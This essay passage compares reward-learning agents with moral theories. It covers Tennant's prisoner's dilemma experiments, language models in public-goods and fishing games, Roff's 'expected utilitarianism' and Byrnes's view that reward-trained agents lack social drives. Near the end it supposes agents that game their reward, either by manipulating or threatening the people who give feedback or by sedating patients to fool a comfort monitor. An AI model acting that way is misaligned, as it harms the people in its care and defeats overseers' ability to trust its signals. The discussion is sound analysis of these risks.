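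In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent got 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperated, 2 if both defected and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Against a selfish opponent, the moral agents ended up as follows:

| Agent | What its reward depended on | Result against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | The selfish agent exploited it in every run |
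| Deontological | A penalty of 5 for defecting after the opponent cooperated | The selfish agent exploited it in every run |
| Kind | A reward of 5 for cooperating | The selfish agent exploited it in every run |
| Egalitarian | How equal the two payoffs were | Both defected in every run |

The utilitarian, deontological and kind agents always cooperated with one another. Two selfish agents always ended up defecting, even though both would have done better by cooperating. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, permanent cooperation would have given each agent a total discounted reward of 30. An agent that defected and then faced permanent defection in return would have got only 4 + 18 = 22. Each agent could see the other's last move, so the threat of retaliation could have sustained cooperation, but the selfish agents did not learn to cooperate this way. The experiment is therefore evidence that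 selfish learners cannot be relied on to discover cooperation even when it would benefit them.

The utilitarian agent was right by its own standard to let the selfish agent exploit it, because cooperating produced a total of 4 + 1 = 5, whereas defecting would have produced 2 + 2 = 4. But the selfish agent received 4 of the 5 and had no reason to change. Tennant and colleagues note that prosocial agents in earlier work, including Hughes's, could also be exploited by other types of agent.

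The egalitarian agent's reward was highest whenever the two payoffs were equal, so it received the same reward for 2 each as for 3 each. Two egalitarian agents defected against each other in half the runs, although they gradually learned to cooperate if they played for longer.

The kind agent's result is the least surprising, because it was rewarded simply for cooperating, much as the circling robot was rewarded for circling. The utilitarian agent's result is more informative, because that agent had to learn which actions raised the total.

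The selfish agents cooperated more in easier games such as the Stag Hunt, where two agents get 5 each if they hunt a stag together and neither can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. Selfish agents learned to cooperate with most of the moral agents in more than 55% of runs, although two selfish agents still defected against each other in 36%. Shaftesbury's natural harmony of interests can therefore exist in some situations, but even then selfish agents do not always cooperate.

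Tennant's team later used moral rewards to train a small language model, Google's Gemma 2, on the prisoner's dilemma. A model that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. Games with two choices are still very different from most moral decisions.

### Language models in public-goods games

Language models trained on human writing do not start out like Tennant's selfish agent. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University tested several of them on a public-goods game. Each player had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pool, which the game doubled and divided equally among all the players.

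In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points adds 200 to the pool and gets 50 back. The player loses 50, but the group as a whole gains 100. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed about 96% of the time, while the company's o1, which had learned by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, contributed about 20% of the time. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it contribute less often. Another 2025 study, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, let models choose in each round whether to join a group whose members could punish free-riders. Some ordinary models cooperated consistently, while o1 and similar reasoning models often did not.

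These results do not establish that training by reward makes models selfish, because the models had not learned to play these games for their own benefit, and GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than how they were trained by reward. A model that reasons for longer may also identify the game as a textbook problem and give the textbook answer, which is to keep the points. That answer does not necessarily mean the model would act selfishly in other situations.

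Ordinary models can also fail at cooperation through poor planning. In a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five language-model agents fished a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish doubled every month up to that limit, so the agents could take 10 tons each, leave 50, and have 100 again the next month. Most models of the time soon emptied the lake, and the best kept fish in it in fewer than 54% of runs. They did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. This is a moral question, but the agents also had a selfish reason to keep the lake full.

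### The designer as legislator

In most of these experiments, cooperation depended on something people supplied, such as a common reward, a dislike of inequality or a large body of human writing. A reward designer is in much the same position as Bentham's legislator, who uses penalties to make selfish people serve the general happiness. If the designer of a pumping program subtracts more than 2 from its reward whenever it pumps hard, pumping gently becomes its best choice whatever the other program does. If she detects hard pumping only one time in four, the penalty must exceed 8, which follows Bentham's rule that less certain punishments should be heavier.

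An agent's reward can omit things that matter to the people it serves. A care robot rewarded only for its patients' survival has no more reason to keep them warm than Bentham's prison contractor would have had if paid only for keeping prisoners alive.

But the designer has more power over her agents than a legislator has over citizens. A legislator can only attach new consequences to the actions of people who already want things. The designer can include the neighbour's water in the reward from the start, and training changes how the program is disposed to act. This is closer to Mill's plan to widen people's sympathies through education. Her penalties also do no harm to the program if it feels nothing, whereas Bentham had to count a criminal's pain as a harm.

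Legislators face constraints that designers of reward-driven agents may not, such as the elections that Bentham's allies favoured. A designer does not need the votes of the people her program affects, and she never receives the reward she defines for it.

Suppose a company trains a program to sell insurance, and each unneeded policy earns the company 3 and costs the customer 4. The program does exactly what the company wants, which closes the first gap, but each such sale lowers total welfare by 1. Customers who notice can buy elsewhere, which gives even a selfish company a reason to treat them better. But the company still has no reason to consider people who never notice the harm, or who are harmed without being customers. Protecting them requires laws or other outside pressure, so the designer needs a legislator too, which again raises Bentham's question of who constrains the legislator.

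Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, recommend combining learning with explicit moral principles, partly because people can inspect and control such principles more easily than values an agent has learned from examples. They leave open who should choose the principles, and say that a system's user could supply them. Leaving this open is reasonable in research on methods, but a user could choose principles as selfishly as a designer could.

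The same review describes another approach, in which researchers design the agents' situation so that the agents learn to behave well by themselves. Some of this work draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose the rules of society without knowing what position they will have in it. The villagers who voted on a water law before drawing lots for the land upstream chose under similar conditions, though somebody has to set up such a draw and decide who takes part.

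### Whether reinforcement learning is utilitarian

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, claims that a moral theory is already built into reinforcement learning. She says that it "smuggles in" a crude form of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most pleasure overall. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A utilitarian judges an action by how much good she expects it to lead to, and a reinforcement learning agent judges an action by the return it expects.
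2. Both need a sign of what is good that is not itself a moral judgement. The utilitarian uses pleasure and pain, and the agent uses reward.
3. Both try to get as much of this good as possible.
4. So a reinforcement learning agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian.

Reward-driven agents and utilitarians both add up quantities and choose the larger sum, but this similarity leaves out whose good counts. A utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure, whereas an agent counts only its own reward, unless the designer has made that reward depend on other people's welfare. If a farmer trained a program to maximise her own pleasure, it would act more like an egoist and divert a stream to her land, whereas a utilitarian would share the water with the farmers downstream.

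Roff says that utilitarianism is not a form of egoism, and that a reinforcement learning agent has no moral feelings and is not social. But some of her examples of utilitarian reasoning are egoistic. In one, a person pushes into a queue because she feels that her time is worth more and that she will enjoy ignoring other people's places. Suppose everyone takes two minutes to serve and she gets ahead of five people. She saves ten minutes and each of the five loses two, so the total waiting time is unchanged. An egoist has a reason to push in, but a utilitarian has none unless the woman's time really is worth more than other people's.

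Roff also says that a maximising agent would plug into Nozick's experience machine. An egoistic hedonist would, but a utilitarian would first have to ask whether she could do more good by staying out to help others. She would not have to ask this if everyone else could plug in too, as Nozick supposed.

The claim is true of some agents. If the two pumping programs are each rewarded with the combined total for the two farms, each chooses whatever is best for both farms together, as a utilitarian concerned only with those farms would. But they do so because the designer chose that reward. She could use the same learning method to train an agent to maximise one man's income or his neighbours' misery. The "hedonistic" part of the claim is also doubtful, since the definition of reward doesn't require the agent to feel pleasure.

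Roff's comparison of the practical problems is more convincing. An agent that maximises one quantity may ignore anything its designer left out, much as critics complain that utilitarians will violate someone's rights to increase total happiness. She suggests that designers might have an agent seek enough reward rather than the most possible, or add constraints such as fairness. These changes could limit the damage a selfish agent does, but an agent that stops when its own farm has enough water still does not take the neighbour's needs into account.

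### Byrnes on missing social drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that agents trained mainly by reward would by default lack the social drives that most people have. He was responding to Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn mostly from their own experience. He agrees that such agents could become extremely capable, but expects them to be callous unless somebody finds a way to give them these drives.

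In an example from Byrnes, an agent watches a man queue for ice cream. It learns that he wants ice cream, that people who queue get some, and that nobody objects. These facts would lead the agent to queue only if it already wanted something it could get by queuing. Most people react differently, because they also want to fit in and to be liked by those they admire. Byrnes thinks these drives are innate and part of the brain's reward function, but that nobody yet knows how they work.

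According to Byrnes, people often assume that an agent that cooperates when it benefits from doing so will also cooperate when it doesn't. Suppose that following the rules is in an agent's interest in 95% of situations. We can infer little from its good behaviour in those situations about how it would act in the other 5%, since a selfish agent would also follow the rules in the 95%. Sidgwick had a similar worry about duty and self-interest.

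Byrnes uses the same reasoning to answer Sutton, who has asked why people assume that future AI systems won't cooperate with them. Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have gained by trading fairly, but they could gain more by killing or enslaving people and taking their land. In the well example, selfish programs cooperate because each can punish the other. If one could destroy the other's pump, the threat of punishment would no longer protect the weaker farm.

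This argument applies less well to current language models. They begin by imitating human writing, so they can learn considerate behaviour without being rewarded for it. Byrnes therefore takes their apparent kindness as some evidence of good behaviour, though not proof. He expects this advantage to shrink as models depend more on reward and less on imitation.

Silver and Sutton propose building the reward from measurements that suit the user's goal and adjusting it using the user's feedback. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Silver has suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice if its actions distressed people and change course. Byrnes replies that an agent might also get good feedback by manipulating or threatening the people who give it, so adding their satisfaction to the reward does not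 ensure that the agent cares about them.

A reward that depends on other people's welfare need not produce an egoist. If a robot earns reward whenever a patient becomes comfortable, training might make it want reward, but it might also make it want the patient to be comfortable. The fact that the robot receives the reward does not determine which it will want.

Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning agents tend to want the things in the world that have usually come just before reward, and only secondarily the reward itself. He also thinks that a reward function that produces compassion probably exists, because he believes human brains learn by reward and some people are compassionate. He objects that Silver and Sutton have not described such a function.

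The robot may come to want whatever usually comes just before the reward, and that may not be the patient's comfort. If it learns from a monitor that measures how relaxed the patient looks, it might come to want relaxed faces, which either a sedative or good care would produce. A designer could test which of these the robot wants by letting it discover that the monitor gives high readings for patients in pain. A robot that wanted its patients to be comfortable would have a reason to report the fault, even though repairing the monitor would lower its reward.
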